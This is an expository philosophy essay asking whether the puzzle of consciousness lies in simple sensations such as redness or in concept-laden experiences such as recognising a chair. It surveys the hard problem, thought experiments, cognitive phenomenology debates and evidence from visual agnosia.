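# Whether the puzzle of consciousness lies in simple sensations or in conceptually rich experience

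## Redness, chairs and the hard problem

Consciousness, in the sense that concerns philosophers, means having experiences, such as seeing a colour, feeling a pain or hearing a voice. Many philosophers and scientists think it is hard to explain why experiences exist at all. When they say why it is hard, they usually point to a simple sensation, such as the redness of a tomato or the hurt of a burn, and much less often to recognising a chair or understanding a sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether simple sensations are the right examples, and the disagreement affects what the puzzle of consciousness is and how anyone might try to solve it.

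*Consciousness* (Frankish 2005), an Open University textbook, introduces its subject with a dental patient coming round from a general anaesthetic. The patient sees a dazzling light, hears a muffled voice, has a metallic taste in the mouth and feels a moment of panic, then recognises the dentist's face and realises that the dentist is speaking the patient's name. Frankish writes that every experience has its own character, instantly recognisable and very difficult to describe. He calls this phenomenal character, or what it is like for someone to have the experience. The wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. When Frankish asks readers to concentrate on how the patient's experiences feel, he names the light, the voice, the taste and the panic, and covers recognising the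 face with "and so on".

### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

In the mid-1990s the philosopher David Chalmers divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one, and much of the later discussion has been framed in those terms, according to Kind (2026) in *Qualia*. The easy problems are about how a system does something, such as how a brain tells one stimulus from another, sorts things into categories, attends to them or reports its own states. Scientists solve such a problem by finding the mechanism responsible. These problems are easy only relative to the hard one, since Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two to work out.

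The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies the brain's processing. Chalmers contrasted this with explaining the gene. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so a biologist who shows how DNA does that has explained the gene. Anyone who then asked why DNA is also a gene would have misunderstood the word. But if a neuroscientist shows how a visual system picks out certain wavelengths, classes them together and enables a person to say "red", someone can still ask why a sensation of red accompanies that processing without making a similar mistake.

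The hard problem applies to categorising as well as to colour. If there is something it is like to recognise a chair, one can ask why there is. Recognising a chair looks at first like plain categorising, which is one of the functions Chalmers had in mind. Redness does not look like a function, and this impression surely accounts for part of colour's appeal as an example.

Another philosopher, Joseph Levine, had already named this difficulty the explanatory gap in 1983. He compared pain with heat. Once physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules, they can show how that motion does everything heat does, and nothing about heat remains to explain. Philosophers use C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever the physical basis of pain turns out to be. If neuroscientists identified pain with the firing of C-fibres, it would still be unclear why that firing feels like this,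 "rather than like that, or rather than nothing at all", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* puts it.

A gap in explanation does not by itself show that experience is non-physical. Physicalists hold that everything that exists is physical, and many accept the gap but deny that it counts against their view. Michael Tye's *Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several reactions. Some philosophers infer that experiences have non-physical qualities. Others think that people lack the concepts to see how experience could be physical, and may always lack them. Still others attribute the gap to the peculiar concepts that people apply to their own experiences, which make one physical fact look like two.

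### Mary, the inverted spectrum and the zombie

Three thought experiments have done the most to persuade people that physical or functional explanation leaves something out. In their usual form, all three are about colours or pains.

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She learns every physical fact about what goes on when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for herself. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see them. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there is more to know than physical information, and that physicalism is false. Some physicalists reply that Mary gains only an ability, such as the ability to recognise or imagine red. Others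 reply that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Jackson eventually sided with the physicalists, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he no longer accepts that Mary learns anything new about how things are.

The inverted spectrum is much older. John Locke supposed in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow and would sort flowers in the same way, so neither could find out. Modern versions usually exchange red and green. Philosophers use them mainly against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, effects and relations to other mental states. If two people could be alike in all those respects while one experiences red and the other green, then functional role does not determine phenomenal character.

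Such a swap probably could not go unnoticed in a human being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person with Locke's inversion would judge the things they call blue to be the lighter ones. People can also distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green. The philosopher Ned Block answers that functionalism fails if there could be any creature whose colour experience was symmetrical enough to invert, even if human colour experience is not. The dispute is then about whether such a creature is possible.

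A zombie is a physical and functional duplicate of a person that has no experience at all. It behaves as the person does and may even talk at length about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* records an early version from 1970, Keith Campbell's "imitation man", whose brain states matched ours exactly but who felt no pains and saw no colours. The zombie argument against physicalism has two premises: zombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible. If both are true, physicalism is false, because it requires the physical facts to guarantee the facts about experience. Daniel Dennett disputes the first premise, arguing that people who believe they have conceived of a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly enough. Other physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible.

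These stories leave unclear where recognition and thought fit. Jackson expected his argument to work for taste, hearing, bodily sensations and any other state with phenomenal character, but that doesn't settle which other states have it. Kind describes the zombie as having thoughts and acting on them, and lacking only the feel of things. This description treats thinking as a function, and anyone who believes that thinking has its own feel will want to add that the zombie lacks that too.

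### One red chair

Suppose that a person walks into a kitchen and sees a red chair. What happens to that person has at least five parts:

- The chair looks a certain shade of red.
- It looks to have a certain shape and size, with four legs, a flat seat and an upright back.
- The person sees it as a chair, at once and without having to work it out.
- The person remembers what it is for, and perhaps who usually sits there.
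- The person thinks "that is a chair".

Philosophers of perception call colour, shape and size low-level properties. Being a chair is a high-level property, like being a pine or a duck. Experiencing only the redness of a red chair, without recognising what is red, would be a simple sensation. Seeing it as a chair is a concept-laden experience, because it involves taking it to be a certain kind of thing. Understanding the sentence "that is a chair" is also a concept-laden experience.

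In ordinary life the five parts occur together, but some of them can occur without others. A person who had never come across furniture could see the chair's colour and shape without knowing it was a chair. Someone who sees only in shades of grey could still recognise it. Most people sit down on a chair without first thinking a sentence about it, and anyone can think the sentence with their eyes shut.

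These cases leave open how much of the whole has a feel. Tye gives the example of two people who look at a telescope from the same angle, only one of whom recognises it. He thinks the telescope looks much the same to both, because both experiences represent the same surfaces, edges and colours. This is a conservative view. Conservatives hold that all phenomenal character is sensory, while liberals hold that recognition or thought can add phenomenal character that is not sensory. The example illustrates Tye's view but gives little support for it, because a liberal who pictures the same two people will say that the telescope looks different to the one who recognises it.

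Shape is a difficult case for the view that the mystery lies entirely in low-level properties. According to the Open University's online course *Introducing consciousness*, the link between a stimulus and its feel seems arbitrary for colours, sounds and smells. Light from a ripe tomato, for example, might seemingly just as well have produced the sensation that goes with green. But it does not seem that a cube might just as well have looked the way a sphere does. So an experience can be basic without seeming arbitrary, and redness is a rather special sensation to use as an example of sensation in general.

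### What different authors mean by qualia

The felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, are called qualia (singular quale). The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the word in 1866, and C. I. Lewis popularized it in 1929 as a name for properties of sense-data. According to a theory popular at the time, sense-data are the private, picture-like objects that people perceive when they look at the world. Few philosophers now believe in sense-data, and in the broadest modern use, qualia are the qualities that make up phenomenal character.

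Some philosophers still use "qualia" more narrowly, and Tye warns that denials of qualia should be treated with some caution. Many authors use the word for features of an experience that do not depend on what it represents. Dennett, who denies that qualia exist, uses a still stronger definition, on which they are private, impossible to describe and impossible to be wrong about. In 1982, Jackson defined qualia as features of bodily sensations especially, but also of certain perceptual experiences, that no amount of physical information includes. A physicalist has to deny that qualia exist in Jackson's sense, even if they experience red vividly.

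Authors also disagree about which experiences have qualia, and their choice of definition can settle whether recognising a chair involves a quale before anyone has argued about it. The philosopher Peter Hacker collects examples in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio reserves the term for "simple sensory qualities", such as the blueness of the sky or the tone of a cello. Two other neuroscientists, Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, assign a different quale to every conscious experience that a person can tell apart from others, whether it is a sensation, an image, a mood or a thought. On Damasio's usage, seeing the chair's redness involves a quale but recognising the chair does not. On Edelman and Tononi's, recognition brings a different quale if a person can tell the experience of seeing the thing as a chair from that of seeing it without knowing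 what it is. Neither usage is evidence about what recognising a chair is like. It is clearer to ask about the phenomenal character of recognition, because that term does not limit the answer to sensations.

Hacker himself thinks the whole idea is a muddle. He writes that a normal person, asked how it feels to see a table or a chair, will wonder what you are after. Seeing a lamp post and seeing a postbox are different experiences because they are experiences of different things, and in most cases neither has any feel. By "how it feels" Hacker means a person's attitude to the experience, such as finding it delightful or dreadful, and in that sense seeing something red usually has no feel either. Pain is his exception, because it is disagreeable by definition. His argument applies equally to redness and chairs, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them as an example.

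### Three questions

People who compare redness with recognising a chair may be asking any of three things.

1. Does recognition have a felt character of its own, beyond the colours, shapes, images and emotions that go with it?
2. Which experiences best show the explanatory gap?
3. Where should a theory of consciousness begin?

Chalmers uses colour to illustrate what is mysterious about consciousness, but he believes that thoughts have a feel too. In a catalogue of experiences from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, which Frankish reprints, he calls colour sensations the paradigm examples of conscious experience and describes pain as another paradigm, "beloved by philosophers". The same catalogue includes thoughts. Chalmers writes that thinking of a lion is subtly different from thinking of the Eiffel Tower, and has a "whiff of leonine quality" about it. These views are consistent, since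 a faint or elusive feel may be real and still make a poor illustration.

If recognition instead had no felt character of its own, the choice of example would be somewhat narrower, because recognition would add no feel for a physical explanation to leave out. That would not settle whether to use colour, pain or smell as the example, or where to begin a theory.

In a 1992 interview with the magazine *Discover*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed to set aside subjective feelings, such as seeing blue or smelling a rose, because science might not be able to explain them. He wanted to study visual awareness first, and his example was a person who looks at a cappuccino and can say that it is a cup with some liquid in it. Koch seems to have agreed that colours and smells are the hardest to explain, and he chose to begin with the cup for that reason. Chalmers could accept the same examples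 of the gap, but he objected that research of this kind explains how information is bound together, stored or reported, and does not explain experience.

A theorist who denies that recognition has any feel of its own might also begin with memory and concepts, on the grounds that these help determine how red things look or how much a burn hurts. If so, redness and pain are less simple than their use as examples suggests. Testing this takes experiments as well as introspection.

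## Whether recognising a thing has a feel of its own

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and philosopher who helped found experimental psychology, thought that people see much less than they suppose. He wrote in 1866 that when we look at a table, we basically see only a rectangular patch. Memory supplies everything we need a table for, and Fechner thought this makes the patch a table. His article, which is about beauty, appears in English in *Fechner (1866): The Aesthetic Association Principle*, by Ortlieb, Kügel and Carbon (2020).

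Fechner's main example was an orange. A yellow varnished wooden ball can have about the same shape and colour, and its smoothness should make it more attractive, but people still prefer the look of the orange as long as they know which is which. Fechner attributed this preference to memories of how oranges smell and taste and of the warm countries where they grow. He thought these memories blend into a single impression rather than coming to mind one after another. He called this impression the object's mental colour, and said it covers the sensation as a transparent glaze covers paint.

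Fechner also wrote that the remembered part merges so thoroughly with the sensation that it seems part of it, and that people notice the difference only when they compare cases like these. So he believed that recognition changes the whole experience of looking at a thing without being a sensation itself. His examples support this less well than he thought, because most of them concern pleasure. He remarked, for instance, that a hilltop castle loses its charm when people learn that it is now a prison. Perhaps the castle looks just as it did and they have only stopped enjoying the view. To show that recognition has a feel of its own, we would need a case where some difference remains after allowing for pleasure and mental images of Italy.

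### The method of phenomenal contrast

Asking people directly about their experience has not settled the matter. Bayne (2009), in *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content*, describes the usual result. The liberal looks at a tomato and finds that there is something it is like to see it as a tomato, and the conservative looks and finds no such thing. Liberals have therefore turned to comparisons rather like Fechner's. Philosophers call the method phenomenal contrast, and in outline it goes like this:

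1. Two experiences match in what reaches the senses, but in only one of them does the person recognise or understand what is there.
2. The two experiences feel different.
3. Recognition or understanding is the best explanation of the difference.
4. So recognition or understanding contributes to phenomenal character.

The best-known visual example comes from the philosopher Susanna Siegel. Someone who knows nothing about trees takes a job cutting down the pines in a forest. At first the employer has to point out the pines, but with practice they gradually come to stand out at a glance. The trees have not changed, but Siegel expects people to agree that looking at them is now a different experience.

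Siegel wants to show that vision itself represents trees as pines. In the reconstruction Sacchi (2025) gives in *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, this requires three claims beyond the outline. The change has to be in the visual part of the experience, not in an accompanying thought or mood. It has to be a change in what the visual experience represents. And the experience has to newly represent the kind, pine, not just a colour or a shape.

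Critics of the first of these claims reply that the expert, on seeing a pine, also judges "that is a pine", and that this judgement may account for the whole difference. Siegel answers with another story, in which someone tells the expert that the forest is a hologram. The expert stops believing that any pines are there, yet the scene does not go back to looking as it did to a beginner. This seems right, but it rules out only belief as the explanation. The expert may still think that these things *seem* to be pines without believing that they are. Sacchi agrees that the story has this limit.

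Alex Byrne disputes the last claim in *Rich or Thin?*, a written debate between Siegel and Byrne (2015). He grants for the sake of argument that things look different to people who have learned to recognise them, and suggests that these people have learned to see a complicated shape, such as the one characteristic of teacups. Having that shape is different from being a teacup, since a rock could have it by chance and a damaged teacup could lack it. If the shape is what they now notice, the new feel comes from seeing a low-level property.

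Byrne supports this with the example of greebles, figures that psychologists use to study how people recognise objects. Being a greeble is just having parts of certain shapes in a certain arrangement, so if greebles look different after practice, the explanation must be that people have come to see that arrangement. If the greebles people usually came across were a kind of fungus, someone learning to recognise the fungus would practise on the same shapes, so it would be odd to need a different explanation of why it looks different afterwards.

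Siegel answers first that a shape abstract enough to fit every pine would probably fit other things as well, and second that interpretation sometimes seems to change how something looks when its shape stays the same. For example, after getting to know someone, a person may realise that a certain twist of the face expresses doubt, and from then on the face may look different. Byrne thinks the first answer fails for teacups, which have smaller bases than mugs and are lower and wider than coffee cups, though he admits that pines are more varied. He replies to the second that Siegel has not shown that the face looks any different.

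The pine example cannot show which of them is right. A person can learn new shapes over long practice, so the beginner and the expert probably differ in more than recognition. Bayne gives a case where recognition is sudden. You are looking at a dog in the distance, in poor light, and then you recognise it. He sees no reason why its colour or shape must look different then. A conservative could reply that the outline becomes better organised, so that some dark patches now look joined together and separate from the grass. They could say much the same about the duck-rabbit picture.

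### Hearing a language before and after learning it

Comparisons using language don't require anyone to learn a new visual shape. In 1994 Galen Strawson imagined Jack, who understands no French, and Jacques, a native French speaker, hearing the same utterance of "La vie est belle" ("life is beautiful"). There is something it is like for each of them to hear it, and it seems different for Jacques because he understands it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* calls this the foreign language argument, maybe the most famous contrast argument for cognitive phenomenology, the non-sensory feel that liberals find in thinking and understanding.

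But the sentence probably doesn't sound the same to both men. People who know a language hear more clearly where one word ends and the next begins, and they attend differently to its speech sounds and intonation. Strawson's example guarantees only that the same sound reaches Jack's and Jacques's ears, while the argument requires that the two men have the same auditory experience.

Charles Siewert, Terence Horgan and John Tienson avoid this problem by using ambiguous sentences. Suppose you hear a recording of "I am going to the bank" twice, and take it to be about money the first time and a river the second. Your knowledge of the language and the word boundaries you hear are the same both times. If the two experiences still feel different, it is harder to find a sensory difference to explain it. You might picture a cashier or a riverbank, but you need not, and most people have no strong emotions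 about either. A conservative can always deny that any difference remains once the pictures and emotions have gone. This denial has some plausibility, because the difference is slight and it is easy to confuse knowing that you have understood a sentence in two ways with feeling two different things.

In an earlier paper, *On the Relationship Between Cognitive and Sensory Phenomenology* (2016), Sacchi describes an experience most readers have probably had. You are so anxious or tired that you read a page in your own language without understanding it, although the words look familiar. Then you calm down, and suddenly the words mean something again. Familiarity cannot explain this contrast, because the words were familiar throughout. But changes in attention and anxiety could explain much of it.

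Siewert also appeals to timing. When you suddenly remember that you have an appointment in five minutes, you may picture the person you are meeting and feel annoyed with yourself. Siewert holds that these come after the remembering, so the first moment may contain no sensory feel. This is hard to check, because people have to report on something that lasted only a moment.

David Pitt argues from self-knowledge, without comparing experiences. He observes that people know immediately which thought they are thinking. Someone who thinks that the pizza is good does not have to work out that the thought is about pizza, or that it is a thought and not a perception. Pitt claims that this immediate knowledge would be impossible unless each type of thought had its own distinctive phenomenal character, and he concludes that each type does. This conclusion goes well beyond Strawson's example, since it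 implies that thinking about pizza feels different from thinking about pasta even without any images or words. The argument also depends on the disputed theory that people are aware of their thoughts directly, with no inference or causal process in between. If people instead know their thoughts through a reliable mechanism in the brain, that mechanism could work without thoughts having a distinctive feel.

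### How conservatives explain the difference

Sacchi and Voltolini (2016), in *Consciousness and Cognition. The Cognitive Phenomenology Debate*, divide conservatives into radicals and moderates. Radicals hold that thinking and judging have no phenomenal character at all. Frank Jackson is one of them. In a 2007 book, he and David Braddon-Mitchell described cognitive states as "prime examples" of states that there is nothing it is like to be in. Moderates, who are far more numerous, accept that there is usually something it is like to think or understand, but they attribute all of it to sensations, images, inner speech and feelings.

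Peter Carruthers wrote in 2005 that thoughts "aren't like anything, in the relevant sense", unless mental images or emotions come with them. Someone who thinks that Paris is a beautiful city may hear the words in their head and picture the city. On Carruthers's view, there is something it is like to hear the words and picture the city, but not to have the thought itself.

Michael Tye gives the fullest account of the French example, in a passage that Bayne quotes. Tye accepts that French sounds different to someone who has learned it. The learner has new emotional responses and images, feels a new familiarity, and no longer strains to follow. The learner also hears the words as more distinct, because the parts of the mind that handle comprehension send signals back to those that process speech sounds. Tye thinks these changes are the whole difference, and that understanding affects the feel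 only by causing them.

Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet appeal to attention to explain the experience of experts who recognise things by sight. An expert on sparrows looks at different parts of the bird than a novice does and notices markings the novice misses. The expert's visual experience is therefore different, but it is still purely sensory, and the novice could presumably have it too by looking at the bird in the same way.

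Jesse Prinz's reply rests on his theory that visual consciousness occurs at an intermediate stage of processing, which represents surfaces and shapes from a point of view. We recognise what kind of thing has those surfaces at a later stage, and Prinz holds that this stage does not enter into phenomenal character. He adds that the conservative view is simpler. Everybody already agrees that sensations and images have a feel, so anyone who posits a second sort of feel has to justify it. This is a reasonable demand, but simplicity counts in favour of a theory only if the theory accounts for everything, and liberals deny that the conservative view does.

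All these replies depend on a distinction between causing a feel and being part of one. Understanding a sentence might cause images, emotions and a clearer impression of the words without being part of what any of this is like, just as an onion can make someone cry without being part of the crying. Tye accepts that understanding has an influence in the French example, but says that "the influence here is causal".

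The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff uses the same distinction to define what liberals have to prove. They must show that some thoughts put a person in a state whose phenomenal character purely sensory states are not enough to provide, where "put" means more than "cause". In Chudnoff's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a reader wonders whether it is true that if *a* is less than 1, then 2 − 2*a* is greater than 0, and then sees why it is: if *a* is less than 1, 2*a* must be less than 2. At that moment the reader may silently repeat the formula, picture the numeral 1 and feel satisfied. Liberals hold that what it is like to see why the statement is true includes something besides the silent words, the picture and the satisfaction, and conservatives deny this.

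People can tell by introspection that two experiences feel different, but they are much worse at telling why. A reader who feels a change when a proof becomes clear cannot tell by introspection alone whether the understanding is part of that change or caused it. Both could be true. Bayne suggests that learning French alters the sound of the words and also adds the feel of their meaning, so showing that the sound changes would not show that nothing else does. Joseph Levine and Anders Nes have explored an intermediate possibility, that knowledge might organise a sensory experience from within, and so help to make it what it is, without adding any non-sensory feel.

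### Patients who can copy things they cannot recognise

Healthy people nearly always recognise what they see clearly, so it would help to find people who see clearly but fail to recognise what they see. People with visual agnosia, a disorder usually caused by brain damage, have trouble recognising things by sight although their basic visual functions seem to work. In 1890 the neurologist Heinrich Lissauer distinguished two forms. People with apperceptive agnosia cannot put together the shape of what they see or copy a drawing of it. People with associative agnosia can copy the drawing accurately but still have no idea what it shows. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described associative agnosia as "a normal percept stripped of its meaning". This is almost exactly what Fechner thought would remain if memory were taken away from the sight of a table.

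In 1971, Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described a patient who, for his first three weeks in hospital, could not identify common objects by sight and did not know what was on his plate until he tasted it. When shown a stethoscope, he correctly described its cord and the round part on the end, but wondered whether it was a watch. He thought a can opener might be a key, and a key might be a file or some other tool. He could name a cigarette lighter only after the examiner lit it. He identified things immediately by touch, so he had not forgotten what they were.

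The patient's sight was good on the tests that Rubens and Benson gave him. He made excellent copies of line drawings that he could not name, matched drawings of objects that he did not recognise, and told apart complex abstract patterns that differed only slightly. He sometimes made mistakes because he took account of flaws in the paper or the printer's ink. His immediate visual memory was also excellent. But he could sort drawings by the kind of thing they showed only after he had named the thing.

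Bayne builds a contrast argument on this case. He thinks it very plausible that things no longer look to the patient as they did before his illness. The patient can still do everything that depends on seeing colours, lines and shapes, so he still experiences those, but he can no longer see a stethoscope as a stethoscope or a comb as a comb. Bayne concludes that seeing things as belonging to kinds is normally part of what visual experience is like. Similar disorders affect the recognition of faces, written words, everyday sounds and music, and he thinks each may take away a different part of normal experience.

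Bayne also uses the patient against Tye's theory of recognition. Tye holds that to recognise a pipe by sight is to have a visual experience of it and, on that basis, to come to believe that it is a pipe. If so, telling the patient what he was looking at should have come close to curing him. When told an object's name, he would usually nod and say "Yes, I see it now", and he could often point out its parts, such as the stem and bowl of a pipe. But if the examiner asked what he would say if told that it was not really a pipe, he answered that he would take the examiner's word for it. He never wavered like this about things he had touched or heard. Bayne takes this to show that belief and ordinary sight together do not amount to recognition.

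This seems fair as a criticism of Tye's theory, but it leaves a gap in the main argument. Nobody can directly compare the patient's experience with a healthy person's, and his ability to copy and match drawings does not show what they were like to look at. A conservative can say that a pipe looked the same to the patient as it does to anyone else, and that he merely did not know what it was. The remark "Yes, I see it now" counts a little against this, since it sounds like a description of a change in how a thing looks, but people also say this when they have only understood something.

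There is also some doubt about whether such patients see shapes normally. Behrmann and Kimchi (2003), in *What Does Visual Agnosia Tell Us About Perceptual Organization*, studied two people with agnosia, S.M. and R.N. Both had normal low-level vision and could do simple kinds of grouping, but neither could take in a display of many elements as a whole. R.N., who was the worse of the two at recognising objects, failed to see the overall structure even in the best conditions. The world probably does look different to people like this, who may see the parts of a thing without seeing how they fit together. This is a difference in the experience of shape, which a conservative can readily accept.

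Bayne anticipates the general worry and makes two replies. The first is that associative agnosia occasionally occurs in a pure form, as he thinks it did in Rubens and Benson's patient. The second is that when patients do have some low-level damage, neurologists have found other people with equally bad sight who can recognise objects. The second reply works well against the idea that agnosia is just poor eyesight, but less well against Behrmann and Kimchi's findings, because their patients passed the low-level tests too. Even excellent copying is not decisive, because a person can copy a drawing line by line without seeing it as a whole.

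Hansen (2018), in *Perception of High-Level Content and the Argument from Associative Agnosia*, agrees with Bayne that the visual experience of people with associative agnosia differs from that of healthy people. But she argues that the explanation that best fits the clinical evidence is compatible with the view that visual experience never represents kinds such as pipes and combs. If she is right, things do look different to these patients, but that difference does not show that recognition has a non-sensory feel.

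### Why the argument stalls

Most people in this debate accept that recognising or understanding something usually makes a difference to a person's overall experience, but they disagree about what that difference consists in. Settling this by comparison would require a case in which understanding came or went while every sensory feature stayed the same. Whether any actual case meets this condition is disputed, so Horgan stipulates one that does. He imagines a man with a device in his brain that gives him all the behaviour, images and emotional responses of a fluent Chinese speaker, although he understands no Chinese. Horgan thinks that such a man is clearly conceivable, and that he lacks the phenomenal character of understanding.

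Fürst (2019), in *On the Conceivability of a Cognitive Phenomenology Zombie*, argues that this example cannot settle the dispute either, because the two sides mean different things by "sensory". If the way Chinese sounds to a fluent speaker depends partly on the speaker's concepts and still counts as sensory, it is unclear whether a man who understands nothing could have the same sensory experience. If "sensory" covers only what someone without those concepts could also experience, the man is easy to imagine, but a conservative who uses the word more broadly can say that he lacks something sensory.

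The phrase "what it is like" causes similar trouble. Tye concedes that there may be a very broad everyday sense in which any conscious difference changes what it is like, but he does not use the phrase that way. If his opponents do, then part of the disagreement is about words. Eric Schwitzgebel has raised another possibility, that some people have a feel of thinking that others lack. Most philosophers dismiss this, though it would explain why careful people give opposite reports when they introspect.

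The 2026 collection in Argumenta's *Issue 22* reassesses the methods for studying high-level perception. Its introduction, *Perceiving High-Level Properties*, asks whether someone who watches a dog chase a tennis ball across a park strictly speaking sees it as a dog. Pines may be a poor example, because Tyler Burge, as Voltolini (2026) notes in *The necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for a higher level property*, allows that people perceive some things as food, as colliding, or as moving by themselves, but denies that anyone perceives the property of being a pine. According to Byrne, Burge and Ned Block also doubt that people perceive the property of being a teacup, which suggests that they would doubt the same of being a chair.

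Conservatives argue from look-alikes. Tye points out that there could be creatures that look exactly like tigers but are not tigers. Since nobody who saw one would have an inaccurate sensation, he concludes that looking like a tiger, in the sense that matters for phenomenal character, is only a matter of stripes, shape and so on. Bayne replies that the same could be said of yellow, because some other property might conceivably look just as yellow does, yet nobody infers that yellow is missing from experience. Başoğlu (2026), in *Appearance-Profile Fixation and Twin-Earth Arguments against High-Levelism*, argues that such reasoning depends on an unstated assumption that if two things match in their rough, picture-like appearance, the experiences of them must match in feel. Liberals can reject that assumption, but conservatives will want an example in which the feel changes and the appearance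 does not, and the two sides disagree about whether any exist.

Liberals about perception, who hold that kinds such as pine or tomato show up in how things look, also disagree with one another about whether the experience of recognising a thing is entirely sensory. Michelle Montague argues that it cannot be, because seeing a tree as a pine requires using the concept of a pine, and using a concept always involves cognitive phenomenology. Sacchi rejects the first claim. Following Block, she holds that a visual system can sort things into categories without using concepts, as it seems to do with colours. She proposes that the experience of seeing a pine as a pine is sensory but has more structure than the experience of its colours and shapes alone, and that people can feel the difference. She borrows from Daniel Burnston the idea that a visual system represents pines as a characteristic pattern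 of variation in low-level features, such as the colour of the leaves and the shape of the trunk.

Sacchi's view of the feel of recognition is close to Byrne's, although she is a liberal about perception and he is not. Both can say that an expert sees a pattern that a beginner misses. They disagree mainly about whether seeing that pattern amounts to seeing a pine. Montague, by contrast, holds that two people could see the same pattern and still have different experiences if only one of them had the concept of a pine.

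## The argument that simple sensations show the puzzle best

Even if recognising a pine or a chair has a feel of its own, colours and pains might still be the better examples of what is hard to explain. Most philosophers seem to think so. According to D’Angelo (2022), in *Emotional Experience and the Senses*, the majority of current philosophical theories of conscious experience assume that sensory experience is the paradigm case. One can defend this assumption as follows:

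1. The puzzle of consciousness is whatever remains after scientists have explained everything that minds do.
2. Recognising, categorising and remembering are things that minds do, so scientists can explain them.
3. If we take them away from the experience of seeing a chair, only colour, shape and some bodily feeling remain.
4. So the puzzle lies in what remains. Concepts and memory make an experience more complicated, but they give no further insight into why it is puzzling.
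5. The best way to study a puzzle is in the simplest case that presents it.
6. So the best examples are simple sensations, such as seeing red or feeling pain.

### Subtracting recognition

The first premise follows from the way Chalmers divides the problems of consciousness. Dennett and others who think nothing is left to explain once we understand the functions will reject it, and they don't need a best example of the puzzle. For everyone else it is a reasonable starting point, though it doesn't specify which experiences will be left unexplained.

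The second premise is true if "recognising" means a capacity. A phone can sort photographs by whether they contain a chair, and an engineer can explain how without mentioning experience. But an engineer can also explain how a sensor tells red from green without mentioning experience. If that explanation leaves the experience of red unexplained, an explanation of how the phone sorts photographs may leave out the experience of recognising a chair.

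The second premise is therefore not enough to establish the third, which is correct only if recognition contributes nothing to experience except a capacity. If liberals are right that recognition has a non-sensory feel, that feel will remain along with the colour and the shape. The subtraction argument cannot support the conservative view, because it already assumes that view. Nobody can check the result by removing recognition from a healthy person's experience. Rubens and Benson's patient, who could copy drawings of things he did not recognise, came fairly close to such a case, but philosophers disagree about what his experience was like.

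Chalmers extends the puzzle beyond colours and pains. His catalogue of experiences includes thoughts, mental images, emotions and a sense of self, which he describes as a background hum accompanying everything else. Wyrwa (2022) points out in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* that Ned Block's 1995 list also includes thoughts and desires, though Block talks about mental images when he explains how thoughts can have phenomenal character.

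Someone who accepts the third premise can accommodate most of this catalogue. Picturing a lion is rather like seeing one, and a good part of fear is a racing heart and a tight stomach. The Open University course on consciousness describes the catalogue as mostly accurate but disputes two items. The first is the claim that thoughts feel different depending on what they are about. The course attributes the feel of thinking mainly to silent speech, sometimes with vague images and emotions. The second is the background hum, which the course's author cannot find. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that Chalmers never meant the hard problem to be only about sensations, but much weaker evidence that thoughts have a feel of their own, because other people look for that feel and do not find it.

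### Simple examples and clear examples

Even if the third premise is right, or the feel of recognition is too faint to matter, the fourth could still be wrong. Concepts and memory might affect how a colour looks or how much a burn hurts, and then they would have helped to produce what remains.

The fifth premise sounds like scientific good sense. Geneticists learned a great deal about inheritance from fruit flies, which breed quickly and are easy to keep. What they learned applied more widely because flies pass on their traits in much the same way as other animals, and geneticists did not conclude that inheritance was special to flies. Redness could likewise be a convenient example of something that is equally puzzling in other experiences.

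Redness is a convenient example because almost everyone who thinks that experiences have phenomenal character agrees that seeing red has some. A philosopher who started with chairs would first have to win the argument between liberals and conservatives. Simple experiences are also very hard to describe, which makes the puzzle vivid. According to the Open University course, complex experiences may be easier to describe because we can break them down. A wine critic can say that a wine smells of peach, antifreeze and grass clippings, but there is little anyone can say to describe the smell of grass clippings.

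The difficulty of describing redness may have little to do with consciousness. We usually describe a thing by listing its parts or features, so a thing in which we can't find any is hard to describe. This may be part of why redness seems mysterious. If so, redness is a slightly misleading example, because it combines the difficulty of describing simple qualities with the difficulty of explaining why there is any experience. We can list the parts of the experience of seeing a chair and still ask why it is like anything to have that experience.

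Simple sensations are therefore a sensible way to introduce the puzzle, but this gives us little reason to think that the puzzle is about them in particular.

### Something it is like for someone

A rival view is that the puzzle is why there is anything it is like for a subject at all, whether the experience is a simple sensation or rich in concepts. This view relies on a distinction that Joseph Levine and Uriah Kriegel have drawn, and that Guillot (2016) examines in *I Me Mine*. Levine looks at a red diskette case beside his computer and picks out two aspects of the experience. It is reddish, when it might have been greenish or painful, and it is reddish *for him*. The case is red too, but there is nothing it is like for the case to be red.

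Levine calls these aspects qualitative character and subjectivity, and Kriegel calls the second subjective character. In Guillot's summary, qualitative character is *what* it is like for me to have an experience, and subjective character is what it is like *for me*.

Kriegel treats qualitative character as a specific form of subjective character. Just as red and blue are specific ways of being coloured, being reddish for me and being trumpet-ish for me are specific ways of being something for me. Qualitative character changes from one experience to the next, while subjective character stays the same. Kriegel holds that an experience's qualitative character makes it the experience it is, and that its subjective character makes it a conscious experience at all.

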